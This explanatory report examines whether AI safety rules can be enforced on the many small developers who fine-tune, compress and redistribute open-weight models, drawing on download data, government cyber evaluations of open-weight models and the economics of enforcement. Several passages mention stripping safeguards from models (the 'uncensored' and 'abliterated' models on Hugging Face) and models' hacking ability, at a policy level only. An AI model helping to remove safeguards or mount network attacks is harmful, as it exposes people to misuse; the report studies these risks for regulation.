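# Can safety rules be enforced when AI is developed by many small actors?

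## What does it mean to enforce safety rules on many small AI developers?

Some companies keep the AI models behind chatbots and image generators on their own computers and let customers use them over the internet. Others publish their models as files that anyone can download, run and change. Thousands of individuals and small firms now adapt these published models to new tasks and build products on them, and sometimes they remove the safeguards against harm. Governments have begun to write safety rules for AI, mostly with a handful of large companies in mind. It is much less clear whether anyone can enforce such rules on these small developers.

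### One model, from training to use

An imaginary app that writes up doctors' notes starts with an upstream developer, the organisation that trains and releases a base model, which is a general model that others adapt into their own versions. Training sets the model's parameters, or weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Training is the most resource-intensive step, and typically only a few organisations carry it out, according to *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026). Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review guided by over 100 experts. In this example, the developer posts the weights online, which makes the base model an open-weight model. Most developers who publish weights keep the training data and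 code to themselves, though people often call their models "open source".

A small firm downloads the weights and trains the model further on a few thousand medical notes. Training an existing model further on a smaller set of data to change what it does is called fine-tuning. The firm can adjust all the weights, or leave them unchanged and train a small add-on file that works only with that exact base model. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training, according to Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*. They call anyone who modifies another organisation's model a downstream developer, a category that includes both hobbyists and multinational corporations.

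The fine-tuned model is still too large for most laptops. A redistributor, an account or firm that repackages other developers' models, shrinks it by storing each weight less precisely. A model with eight billion weights fills about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight but about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits, which is small enough for many ordinary computers. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced five years of model downloads and found that organisations that compress, fine-tune and repackage base models had become a separate layer between the original developers and the users.

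The redistributor uploads the compressed version to a model hub, a website where people share and download models. Hugging Face, the main hub, holds more than two million models, according to *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026). Finally, an app developer downloads the file, puts it on a rented server, adds a user interface and a payment page, and sells access to clinics. The clinics may never learn which base model they are using.

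Real chains are messier than this. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* found that steps often run in parallel, repeat or are skipped, and that one company may hold several roles. A hobbyist working alone on one machine can do everything after the base training. None of the three examples, the medical firm, the redistributor and the app developer, could have built the base model. They are all small actors, meaning individuals or small firms that modify, repackage or deploy AI models without training large ones from scratch.

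### Why nobody can recall a published model

If the upstream developer had kept the weights on its own computers, every request would have had to pass through those computers. Even fine-tuning can be done there. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) gives the example of two firms that make legal assistants by fine-tuning OpenAI's models on their own legal data, with the model provider also supplying the computing infrastructure. A provider that hosts its model can turn away a customer, correct a fault for everyone at once, or switch the model off.

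Anthropic, a large American developer, did the last of these in June 2026, after the US government ordered it on national security grounds to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company could comply only by disabling both models for every customer. It announced the shutdown the day it received the order. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company later restored access in stages, letting more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos again and restoring general access to Fable at the end of the month.

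In April 2024, Microsoft researchers published the weights of a language model called WizardLM 2, then deleted them a few hours later after discovering that they had missed a required safety test. 404 Media reported that by then several people had downloaded the model and uploaded it again to Hugging Face and to GitHub, a site for sharing software. Microsoft had no power over those copies.

Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can run it without any contact with its developer, so the developer can't switch it off. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that the developer also can't see what people do with the model, and that a corrected version helps only where users choose to install it. Withdrawing an open-weight model from download hubs therefore only makes copies harder to find. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*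 counts this as a significant barrier to many casual malicious users, though not to motivated ones, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* predicts that halting downloads will slow a model's spread.

### What a safety rule may demand

Most proposed rules would require small actors to do one or more of four things: test a modified model for new dangerous capabilities before release, report incidents after release, keep the safeguards that came with the base model, and exclude forbidden functions, such as turning a photograph of a clothed person into a nude. Williams and colleagues discuss the first two. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop a model from causing harm. Some safeguards are trained into the model's weights, such as a refusal to explain how to make a nerve agent. Others are added outside the weights, such as a separate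 filter that blocks certain images.

Some of these demands are much easier for an outsider to check than others. An inspector can find a forbidden function by opening the app that sells it, and anyone can download a published model and check whether its safeguards still work. Testing is recorded only in the firm's own files, and incident reporting depends largely on the firm that has the most to lose from it. None of the four is easy to check when someone runs a modified model privately at home.

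Safety rules can be set through terms of use and licences as well as laws. A model hub can set terms for its users, and an upstream developer can attach a licence that prohibits harmful applications. Licences have been a weak tool so far. Partnership on AI notes that usually only the rights holder or its agent can enforce them, and that someone would have to pay for the enforcement.

### Four tests of enforcement

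A published rule may change nothing, and so may a large number of fines. Enforcement in the full sense has to pass four tests:

1. Coverage: the rule applies to the actor in question.
2. Detection: somebody with the power to act notices violations.
3. Consequence: a penalty follows, or a refusal of service.
4. Result: the harm falls, instead of moving elsewhere.

A safety rule can fail to cover a developer because they live in another country or because the statute defines "modifier" too narrowly to include them. The consequences of breaking a rule can include being refused service as well as being fined. If a model hub deletes a small developer's account, or a bank stops handling their payments, that may affect them more than a fine nobody collects.

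Losses at the first three tests multiply. Suppose a law covers 90% of the actors who matter, the authorities notice half of the violations, and half of those they notice lead to a penalty. Only 22.5% of violations are then penalized, even though no single figure looks disastrous.

Officials most easily skip the result test, because removals and fines are simple to count. But a regulator who counts only closures will record a success even when the banned activity has just moved to another place, supplier or service, which is known as displacement. Measuring harm is hard in AI. In 2025, Williams and colleagues looked for verifiable cases in which a downstream developer had caused concrete harm and found surprisingly few. They suspect this is partly because it is difficult to prove that a modification was to blame. If a harm can't be properly attributed, regulators will struggle to show that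 it has fallen.

The tests can be applied to a case from November 2026, when Hugging Face removed a model that its maker had marketed for cyberattacks but left many similar ones up, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July the hub had held more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored" or "abliterated", which mean that someone has removed the safety filters. The rule is the hub's own content policy. Its coverage of uploaders is fairly good, but Partnership on AI observes that enforcement through user accounts is much less effective against people who only download. Detection should also be easy because uploaders label the models themselves, although a tag does not prove a breach. The policy is weak on consequence and result, because only one model was removed and anyone who wanted it could choose among thousands of others.

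### Three kinds of small actor

How much each test matters depends on whose behavior the rule has to change. Some small actors are willing to comply but lack the means or the knowledge. The medical-notes firm is probably one of them. Williams and colleagues and Tse and colleagues both cite earlier experiments showing that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can unintentionally weaken a model's safeguards. The firm may also know too little about how the upstream developer built the model to tell what the fine-tuning has damaged. A fine does little to help such a firm comply unless someone also gives it a test it can afford and instructions it can follow.

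Others comply only if it is in their interest. A redistributor who gains downloads by offering an uncensored version, or an app developer who saves a month by skipping tests, will weigh that gain against the chance and size of a penalty. Detection and penalties matter most for this group. The group can also grow, because a firm that is willing to comply may start to make the same calculation if it keeps losing customers to careless rivals.

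A third group intends harm. They strip out safeguards, and the threat of a penalty does little to deter them if they expect to stay anonymous. Denying them the model, the computing power or the customers may work better. Running and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect misuse of those models to be concentrated among well-resourced actors. Smaller models require much less of both.

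Partnership on AI draws a similar line between reckless use, which comes from misguided or uninformed actions, and deliberate misuse. It recommends product-safety rules for recklessness and, for misuse, public safety measures outside the AI industry, such as security protocols in biology laboratories. But in practice, an inspector who finds a model with broken safeguards cannot tell from the file whether its maker was ignorant, greedy or malicious.

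### Two kinds of harm

How much compliance is enough depends on the harm. Some harms are the sum of many separate incidents. Each fraudulent message or fake nude image has its own victim, so each one prevented is a gain. If 80% of small actors obey a rule against such a harm, and the rest cause an average amount of it, the harm falls by 80%. The rest probably cause more than average, because those who gain most from the harm are the last to comply. If they had been causing half of the damage, 80% compliance would remove only the other half, which is still a large gain.

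With other harms, a single failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The standard example is a model that gives real help to someone building a biological weapon. Suppose 1,000 small actors could each release a dangerous version of some model, and each one that ignores the rule has an independent 1% chance of enabling a catastrophe. (The numbers are invented.) If nobody complies, catastrophe is practically certain. With 80% compliance, which would remove most of an additive harm, 200 actors still ignore the rule, and the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Bringing the chance just under 10% takes 99% compliance, which leaves ten actors ignoring the rule.

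Copying makes matters worse because only one person has to remove a model's safeguards. Tse and colleagues warn that this person can then pass the modified model on to a large number of users. Those users need no skill in removing safeguards. Copying also affects additive harms, since one published model that undresses people in photographs can supply any number of apps. But somebody still has to run each app, advertise it and collect the money, and a regulator can act at any of those points. A regulator doesn't have those opportunities with a lone user who wants dangerous instructions from a downloaded model.

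The kind of harm a modified model can cause depends largely on how capable it is. A weak model stripped of its safeguards may produce little more than abusive text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap stays small, a capability that first appears in a hosted model, which its owner can still withdraw, will be available for anyone to download and modify about a year later.

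## Who are the small actors, and how much do they depend on large ones?

The closest thing to a register of people who modify AI models is Hugging Face's record of what people upload and how often others download it. Longpre and colleagues, several of whom work at the company, studied that record for June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and excluded models with fewer than 200 downloads. The exclusion removed more than half of the 1.88 million models on the hub but only 2.4% of the downloads, so most models published there are hardly used. The remaining 851,000 models had 2.2 billion downloads in total.

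### Who makes the models that people download

Google, Meta and OpenAI together accounted for 40–60% of downloads before late 2022, but their share had become marginal by 2025. The share for companies of all kinds fell from about 70% to 37%, while the share for users who declare no affiliation rose from 17% to 39%. Over the whole period, a single user account called Bingsu received 5.3% of downloads, more than Meta's 4.6%. The change sped up after the 2022 release of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with published weights. Thousands of people began to make and share small add-on files for it, many for particular artistic styles.

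Chinese developers and redistributors also gained share of downloads among models published in the year to August 2025. Chinese developers took 17.1% of downloads, compared with 15.8% for American developers. Two Chinese model families, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, alone accounted for 14%. Three redistributors (lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community) took over 22%, more than any national industry in the data.

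Longpre and colleagues track such shifts with two measures of concentration from economics. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is the sum of the squared market shares. A single developer with the whole market gives an index of 1, and four developers with a quarter each give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25. Squaring shrinks small shares to almost nothing, so the index mainly reflects the largest developers. The Gini coefficient measures how unequal the shares are across all developers, large and small. It is 0 if all developers have the same share and approaches 1 if a few have nearly everything.

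The Herfindahl-Hirschman index and the Gini coefficient can give very different impressions of the same market. Suppose that ten of 1,000 developers have 9% of downloads each and the other 990 share the remaining 10% equally. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index is only about 0.08, because no single developer dominates, but the Gini coefficient is 0.89. A competition authority might see little to worry about, but a safety regulator could cover 90% of downloads by watching ten developers.

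In the real data, market concentration fell steeply, especially around early 2024, then began to rise again in 2025 as the leading Chinese models pulled ahead. Longpre and colleagues suspect a cycle in which a new technology spreads the market across more developers, and the market then concentrates again around the most successful ones. They may be right, but one year of rising concentration is weak evidence.

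Downloads are also a rough guide to use. Automated software keeps fetching old models that nobody really needs, so for many of their figures Longpre and colleagues counted only downloads within a year of a model's creation. They had no similar correction for undercounting, which occurs when a single download puts a model on a server with a million customers. The rankings also leave out app developers who download models but never upload any. The figures therefore describe small actors who publish models, and those who only deploy them are harder to count. Williams and colleagues expect the number of people and firms who modify models to keep growing.

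### What passes from parent to child

*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces how these models descend from one another. It collects the descriptions of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and builds family trees from the links that uploaders declared between their models and the ones they modified. One tree starts from an IBM language model and contains 146 descendants over five generations. IBM's model has eighteen direct children, of which five are fine-tuned and thirteen are compressed. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tuned, have children of their own. Some other lines on Hugging Face run to nearly 40 generations.

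The conditions an upstream developer attaches to a model often don't carry over to the models derived from it. Laufer and colleagues compared the licences of parent and child models across 320,065 links and found that they differed in 15%, or about 48,000 cases. Most of the changes were from restrictive or commercial licences to looser ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who distributes a modified version to include the agreement, and it prohibits uses such as sexual chatbots. When a child of a Gemma model has a different licence, it is most often Apache 2.0 or MIT, two standard software licences that contain neither condition.

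Laufer and colleagues conclude that the pull towards openness outweighs the fear of legal enforcement. Their data don't show whether uploaders change licences in defiance of the terms or out of carelessness, since an uploader may just pick a familiar licence from a menu. A change of licence is also not always a breach. Either way, the next developer sees a permissive label and has little reason to suspect that the model was built from one with restrictions.

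Modified models also come with less information. Most uploads with known relatives have a model card, a page that should describe the model's purpose and risks. A modified model's card is on average about half as long as its parent's, and roughly 30% of modified models have a card whose wording suggests it was generated automatically. These findings cover only uploaders who declared a parent. If someone conceals where a model came from, it will appear to be the start of a new family, and such people seem unlikely to take more care over licences and documentation than the rest.

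### Many modifiers, few suppliers

Anyone can modify a public base model, but someone has to pay to train it first, which costs far more than any modification. Once the model is public, another copy costs almost nothing. One developer's spending can therefore support thousands of modifiers, who have little reason to train a base model themselves.

One result from Longpre and colleagues seems to contradict this. When they credited each download of an adapted model to the developer of the original, developers outside the top twenty still had more than half of the market. This may be partly because the researchers traced parentage only for the most popular models, which cover about half of all downloads. Most downloaded models are also very small. The median one in 2025 had 406 million parameters, against a mean of 20.8 billion. A university group or a determined hobbyist can train a model with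 400 million parameters from scratch, so the supply of small base models is dispersed.

Small actors who want the most capable open-weight models depend on a handful of firms continuing to publish them. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reproduces a ranking from September 2026 in which closed models, meaning those whose weights the developer keeps private, hold the top four places and open-weight models the next four. Three Chinese companies, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, made the open-weight models that government testers singled out this year as the strongest at hacking.

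### How far behind are the models anyone can download?

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the best open-weight models performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. The lag had been 6 to 10 months for open-weight models from January to September 2025.

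One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 separate hacking problems at four levels of difficulty. The easiest were for people with a technical background but little security knowledge, and the eight hardest would normally require an expert with over ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each problem and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February, at all four levels. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

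The other test was a simulated company network of about twenty computers called The Last Ones. Breaking into it completely takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older, and V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives this test less weight because AISI has fewer networks to test on than separate problems. The network also has no defenders who might notice an intruder.

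The open-weight models were cheaper to use. At the developers' advertised prices, a full run on the simulated network cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On problems that both models in a pair solved every time, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per problem compared with $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 compared with $0.28 for V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts on a network with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. This helps only if V4-Pro sometimes succeeds, which it may not do on long attacks.

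AISI thinks its figures slightly underestimate the open-weight models, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them, and it warns against applying the figures to other fields. A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. An open-weight model that matches a closed model from just before such a jump can be only a few months behind but still far weaker than the best closed models available at the time.

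*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by UK AISI and its American counterpart, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, was better at cyber tasks than GLM-5.2 but well below the leading closed models. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the most capable American models. Another test asked models to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome into working attacks. The best closed models ran code of their own choosing in 20 of the 41 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

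Yet Kimi K3 also completed the whole network attack in one of its ten runs. In earlier tests, only four publicly released models had done so, all of them closed, and the best of those succeed in six or seven runs out of ten. Even a one-in-ten success rate threatens a company with a weakly defended network, because an attacker can try again. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, describes a similar pattern on a different set of long attacks. No publicly evaluated model could solve any of them at the end of 2025, closed models began to solve some in early 2026, and Kimi K3 now does too. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to knowledge of hacking.

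Newer measurements do not show the gap closing. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, now the best open-weight model on the research group Epoch AI's combined index of hacking tests, scores where closed models did six to seven months earlier. The method differs from AISI's, so this does not prove that the gap has widened either. The lag in general ability looks shorter. Mozilla puts it at a little over four months, based on the length of tasks that models can complete. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) calculated on December 3 that Moonshot's newer Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the best closed models and Amazon's open-weight Ergo was 177 days behind.

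Most small actors can download such a model, but to run it they would have to rent machines or pay a hosting company. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would fill about 1,400 gigabytes, 350 times as much as the eight-billion-parameter model that fits on an ordinary computer. Moonshot's licence also requires some hosting companies to sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A small actor using a model this large therefore depends on one large firm for the weights and often on another for the hardware.

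### Could small actors train base models together?

Small actors would escape the first kind of dependence if they could pool their computers and train a base model themselves. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, call this decentralised training, where many independent contributors lend their machines over the internet and no central body is in charge. They distinguish it from distributed training, where a single organisation spreads a training run over several distant data centres.

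The main obstacle is communication. During training, software repeatedly calculates how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors, then adjusts all the weights slightly. In a common arrangement, many groups of chips each hold a full copy of the model and process different text. After every step, they exchange their proposed changes so that the copies stay identical. In a data centre, a whole step can take less than a second. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that over home connections that upload 60 megabits per second, one exchange for a model with 671 billion parameters would take about eight days. The training run needs about 235,000 exchanges, so it would last around 5,000 years.

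Researchers have found two ways around this. Participants can train alone for many steps before they exchange anything, and they can send only the largest changes, in rounded form. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) combined the two. Its participants trained for about 20 minutes at a time, compressed the resulting changes more than 146-fold, and exchanged them in 70 seconds. At least 70 participants took part over the whole run, about 17 at a time. They trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens, and it performs roughly as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023. It scored 67.1% against Llama's 65.6% on a broad test of knowledge, and 80.6% against 84.3% on a test of everyday inference.

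Few hobbyists could have helped train Covenant-72B. Each participant had to hold the whole model in memory, along with the extra data that training requires, so the organisers expected everyone to bring at least eight B200s, Nvidia chips built for data centres. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that needed less memory per machine because the model was split into seven parts. Each machine held one part and passed its results to a machine with the next, so people could take part with ordinary graphics cards. Over 40 days, 330 machines trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters, at 63% of the efficiency of a data centre. The model was much smaller than Covenant-72B, and any of today's small actors could download a better one for free.

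Organisers also have to coordinate strangers who may vanish, make mistakes or try to collect rewards for work they haven't done. In the *Agora* run, machines joined 669 times and left 607 times. Pluralis Research, the company behind it, operates a service that admits each newcomer, checks its software and assigns it a part of the model. In the Covenant run, a validator tested whether each contribution improved the model before including it, and participants exchanged their changes through storage space at Cloudflare, a large American internet company. An authority that wanted to stop either run could therefore have contacted a company involved in it. Kryś and colleagues describe a more decentralised form in which participants check one another and nobody could switch the run off, but they found in 2025 that no project had fully achieved it.

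Small actors trail large ones most in computing power. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the biggest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest models of the time. Covenant-72B is in the same range, at about 5 × 10²³ operations by the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. The computation used in decentralised runs has been growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the leading companies. If both trends continued, decentralised runs would catch up after about five and a half years.

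Epoch AI considers it unlikely that decentralised training will produce a leading model this decade. Folding@home, in which volunteers lent their computers to medical research, was the largest project of its kind. At its peak it could have performed about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a model of GPT-4's generation but not a leading one today. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money for taking part, has equipment worth about $30 billion, and the same sum spent on AI chips would be enough to train a leading model. Whether decentralised training can produce one therefore depends more on finding a way to pay participants than on engineering.

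Large companies can use the same techniques. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a hypothetical 10-gigawatt training run spread over a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. Kryś and colleagues expect the leading firms to adopt any method that proves useful and to stay ahead.

Outsiders who borrow a data centre have come closer to the leading companies than those who train without one. Marin, an open research project that began at Stanford University, started training a model with 535 billion parameters in August 2026. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) reports that a foundation set up by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and his wife donated the computing power. The run takes about three months on eleven racks of Nvidia's advanced chips, according to a Chinese news article, Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程*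 (2026). It requires some 2.7 × 10²⁴ operations, more than five times as many as Covenant-72B. Simpson (2026), in *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan*, describes using shared public computers in the European Union to work on a model with about a trillion parameters. Such projects make outsiders less dependent on the large AI companies, but whoever lends the machines can attach conditions or refuse.

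### Distillation and falling costs

One cheaper way to build a capable model is distillation, which means training it on a stronger model's answers. Kryś and colleagues list it among the main ways AI capabilities may spread. The US government's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's models, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* argues that Kimi K3's weak results on cyberattacks support the charge. Those results are at most a hint. A distilled model might well lack skills that the original refuses to display, but so would a model whose developer had put less effort into hacking.

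A small actor can also use distillation, by collecting answers from a strong "teacher" model and fine-tuning an open-weight model on them. This saves a great deal of money and expert labour, but the small actor still depends on large companies, which usually made both models. If the teacher is hosted, its owner can close the small actor's account, whereas one good open-weight release may improve many weaker models.

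Small actors are also becoming less dependent on large ones as training takes less computation, though with a delay. Covenant-72B matched Llama 2 70B on several tests with a little over half of the computation, by the same rule of thumb. Lidin and colleagues caution that the two runs also differed in their data and methods, but a loose group of strangers still produced in 2026 roughly what one of the world's largest companies had produced in 2023.

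The main question for safety rules is how soon small actors can gain a particular dangerous ability, even if the leading companies have moved on by then. Suppose, using invented figures, that a model with that ability costs $200 million to train today and that the cost of reaching the same level falls by two-thirds each year. After four years it would be about $2.5 million, which a medium-sized company or a well-organised group of enthusiasts could raise. If large developers stopped publishing weights tomorrow, small actors would have to wait years for such an ability instead of months, but they would probably still get it.

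## Why are many small firms harder to regulate than a few large ones?

A regulator could assign a team of inspectors to each of the few companies that train leading base models, but not to each of thousands of small actors. Small firms also can't pay as large a penalty when they are caught, and each firm that breaks a rule makes it slightly safer for the next one to do the same. Economists have worked out how these problems combine, starting from a simple account of why people obey rules.

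### When a penalty deters

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker 1974, first published in 1968) treats breaking the law as a choice people make when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and money. On this view, offenders have the same basic motivation as everyone else but differ in what they stand to gain or lose.

Becker writes the expected utility of an offence as p × U(Y − f) + (1 − p) × U(Y). Here p is the probability of conviction, Y is the income from the offence, f is the penalty in money, and U converts income into satisfaction. For a firm that cares only about its average profit, this reduces to Y − pf. Suppose the offence is skipping a safety test that costs c. A firm that runs the test keeps Y − c, so it complies if

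p × f ≥ c.

If a required test costs $40,000 and half of violators are penalized, a fine of $80,000 is enough to deter firms from skipping it. If only 1% are penalized, the fine has to be $4 million. Becker pointed out that the second policy is cheaper to run, because catching offenders takes police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. If offenders were indifferent to risk, the cheapest policy would be to catch very few of them and impose enormous fines.

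Offenders seem to respond more to the chance of conviction than to the size of the penalty. In Becker's model, this means they like risk. Kleiman (2005), in *When Brute Force Fails*, thinks instead that many are impulsive and badly informed, so a severe penalty that may come years later does little to deter them.

### Firms that cannot pay

Huge fines also fail against firms with little money. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, showed that someone who owns $30,000 will treat a liability of $100,000 exactly like one of $30,000. Economists call such people and firms judgment-proof, meaning too poor to pay the penalty or damages that would deter them. If a firm owns a, the condition for compliance becomes

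p × (the smaller of f and a) ≥ c.

A firm that owns $150,000 can't lose more than that, so it will pay for a $40,000 test only if its chance of a penalty is at least 27%, however large the official fine. A company with $10 billion in assets might spend $10 million a year on compliance, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a penalty could be enough to make it comply.

Shavell's model concerns damages after an accident. Suppose an untested product has a 10% chance each year of causing $1 million of harm, and a $40,000 test cuts the chance to 2%. The test prevents $80,000 of expected harm, so it is worth doing. But a firm with $150,000 can't pay more than that in damages, so the test would save it only 8% of $150,000, or $12,000, and it skips the test. It might also stay in business for a profit of $50,000 a year while causing $100,000 a year in expected harm.

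Whether a firm runs the test depends partly on the legal rule. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for any harm it causes, the firm in this example runs the test only if it owns at least $500,000. Under a negligence rule, a firm that has taken proper care pays nothing, so testing removes the whole expected payment and the firm runs the test if it owns at least $400,000. The firm with $150,000 doesn't run the test under either rule.

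Such a firm would not buy insurance voluntarily either, because most of the premium would cover losses that it would never have to pay. A law could make insurance compulsory. If the insurer can check whether the firm ran the test, it might charge $20,000 with the test and $100,000 without, and the firm will test. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way and the firm has no reason to test. Shavell warns that compulsory insurance can then make firms less careful than they were without it.

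Requiring firms to have a minimum level of assets would keep out those that could do serious damage and not pay for it. But *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) notes that this may also shut out firms that ought to be in business. In its example, a tested product causes $20,000 of expected harm a year, which a firm might easily be able to pay without owning $1 million in assets. Other remedies include safety rules that apply before any harm occurs, shared liability for a richer party that can control the firm, and prison, which is costly to society.

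### Safety in numbers

The chance of a penalty, which we have so far treated as fixed, depends in practice on how many other firms are breaking the rule, because an agency can handle only so many cases a year. Kleiman compares offenders to prey animals that find safety in numbers. Violations swamp enforcement when they become so common that the agency can no longer punish enough of them to deter firms.

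Suppose that 5,000 developers fall under a rule that costs each of them $40,000 a year to follow. The agency can penalize 500 violators a year, and no firm can pay more than $150,000. These figures are invented. Assume also that the firms care only about money and know how many others are violating. Suppose too that the agency can identify every violator and chooses at random which 500 to penalize.

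If all 5,000 violate, each has a 10% chance of a penalty. The expected penalty is $15,000, so violating is cheaper than complying. A fine of $400,000 would restore the balance, but no firm has $400,000. With fewer violators, each one runs a greater risk:

| Violators | Chance of a penalty | Expected penalty | Does compliance pay at $40,000? | At $10,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 100% | $150,000 | Yes | Yes |
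| 1,000 | 50% | $75,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 1,875 | 26.7% | $40,000 | Just | Yes |
| 2,500 | 20% | $30,000 | No | Yes |
| 5,000 | 10% | $15,000 | No | Yes |

When 1,875 firms or fewer are violating the rules, a violator does better by complying. Each firm that switches raises the risk for the remaining violators, until none are left. When more than 1,875 are violating, compliant firms do better by violating too, until every firm does. The same law and agency can therefore lead to either full compliance or full violation, and both outcomes are stable.

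If compliance costs $10,000 instead, a firm saves money by complying even when all the others violate, so full compliance is the only stable outcome. A free testing tool that cut the cost that far would improve compliance more than doubling the agency's capacity to 1,000 penalties a year, because with 5,000 violators the expected penalty would still be only $30,000.

Much depends on whether the agency knows which firms are breaking the rule. Suppose it can inspect 500 firms a year but must choose them at random. Each firm then has a 10% chance of being inspected, whatever the others do. The expected penalty is always $15,000, so a rule that costs $40,000 to follow fails even if every firm starts out obeying it. Outsiders can check the safeguards in published models, so rules about those safeguards are closer to the case where the agency knows who the violators are. Rules about testing before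 release are closer to the case of random inspection.

Suppose instead that five large firms did all of this business, each with compliance costs of $40 million a year and billions in assets. They would have better lawyers, so a case against one of them might take as much work as 500 cases against small firms, and the agency could then bring only one case a year. Even if all five violated the rules, each would have a 20% chance of a penalty. A fine of $200 million would then make compliance worthwhile, and firms of that size could pay it.

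### Losing control and regaining it

Restoring compliance can cost a regulator far more than maintaining it. *The Role of Warnings in Regulation* (Nyborg and Telle, 2003) models a pollution regulator with a fixed budget for prosecutions, in which every dollar spent on a case adds two dollars to the penalty. If there are 1,000 firms and compliance costs each of them $20,000, a budget just over $10,000 keeps them all compliant, because a firm that violated alone would face a penalty larger than the cost of complying. The regulator doesn't have to spend the money. But if all 1,000 firms are already violating, the regulator has to threaten all of them at once, which takes more than $10 million.

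Honest mistakes can push firms from the good outcome to the bad one. Nyborg and Telle give the regulator a budget of $100,000, which is enough to deter violations as long as no more than ten firms break the rule. They suppose that each firm has a 0.8% chance of breaking it by accident in each period, so on average eight firms do. The chance that more than ten do is 18% per period, and the regulator is more than 95% likely to lose control within 15 periods.

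Warnings almost remove this danger in the model. If a warned firm can escape a penalty by correcting the fault, the regulator spends its prosecution budget only on firms that don't. This helps explain why environmental agencies so often start with a warning letter. But Nyborg and Telle assume that the regulator checks every firm in every period, and they say warnings may be less useful where violations are hard to detect.

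They also assume that firms make mistakes independently, which is doubtful for AI. If thousands of developers fine-tune the same base model, and fine-tuning easily damages its safeguards, many of them could break a rule at the same time. A warning would then help only if it came with a way to repair the safeguards.

An agency that has lost control can concentrate on a few violators at a time. In the example, it could publish a ranking of all 5,000 developers and promise to penalize violators in that order. The top 500 face a certain penalty of $150,000, so they comply. The next 500 can see that the agency won't need to bring cases against the firms above them, so they comply too, and so on down the list. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Positive feedback and strategic enforcement* (2009), a blog post on Kleiman's work, adds that even a temporary increase in enforcement can have a lasting effect if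 it moves people from widespread violation to widespread compliance.

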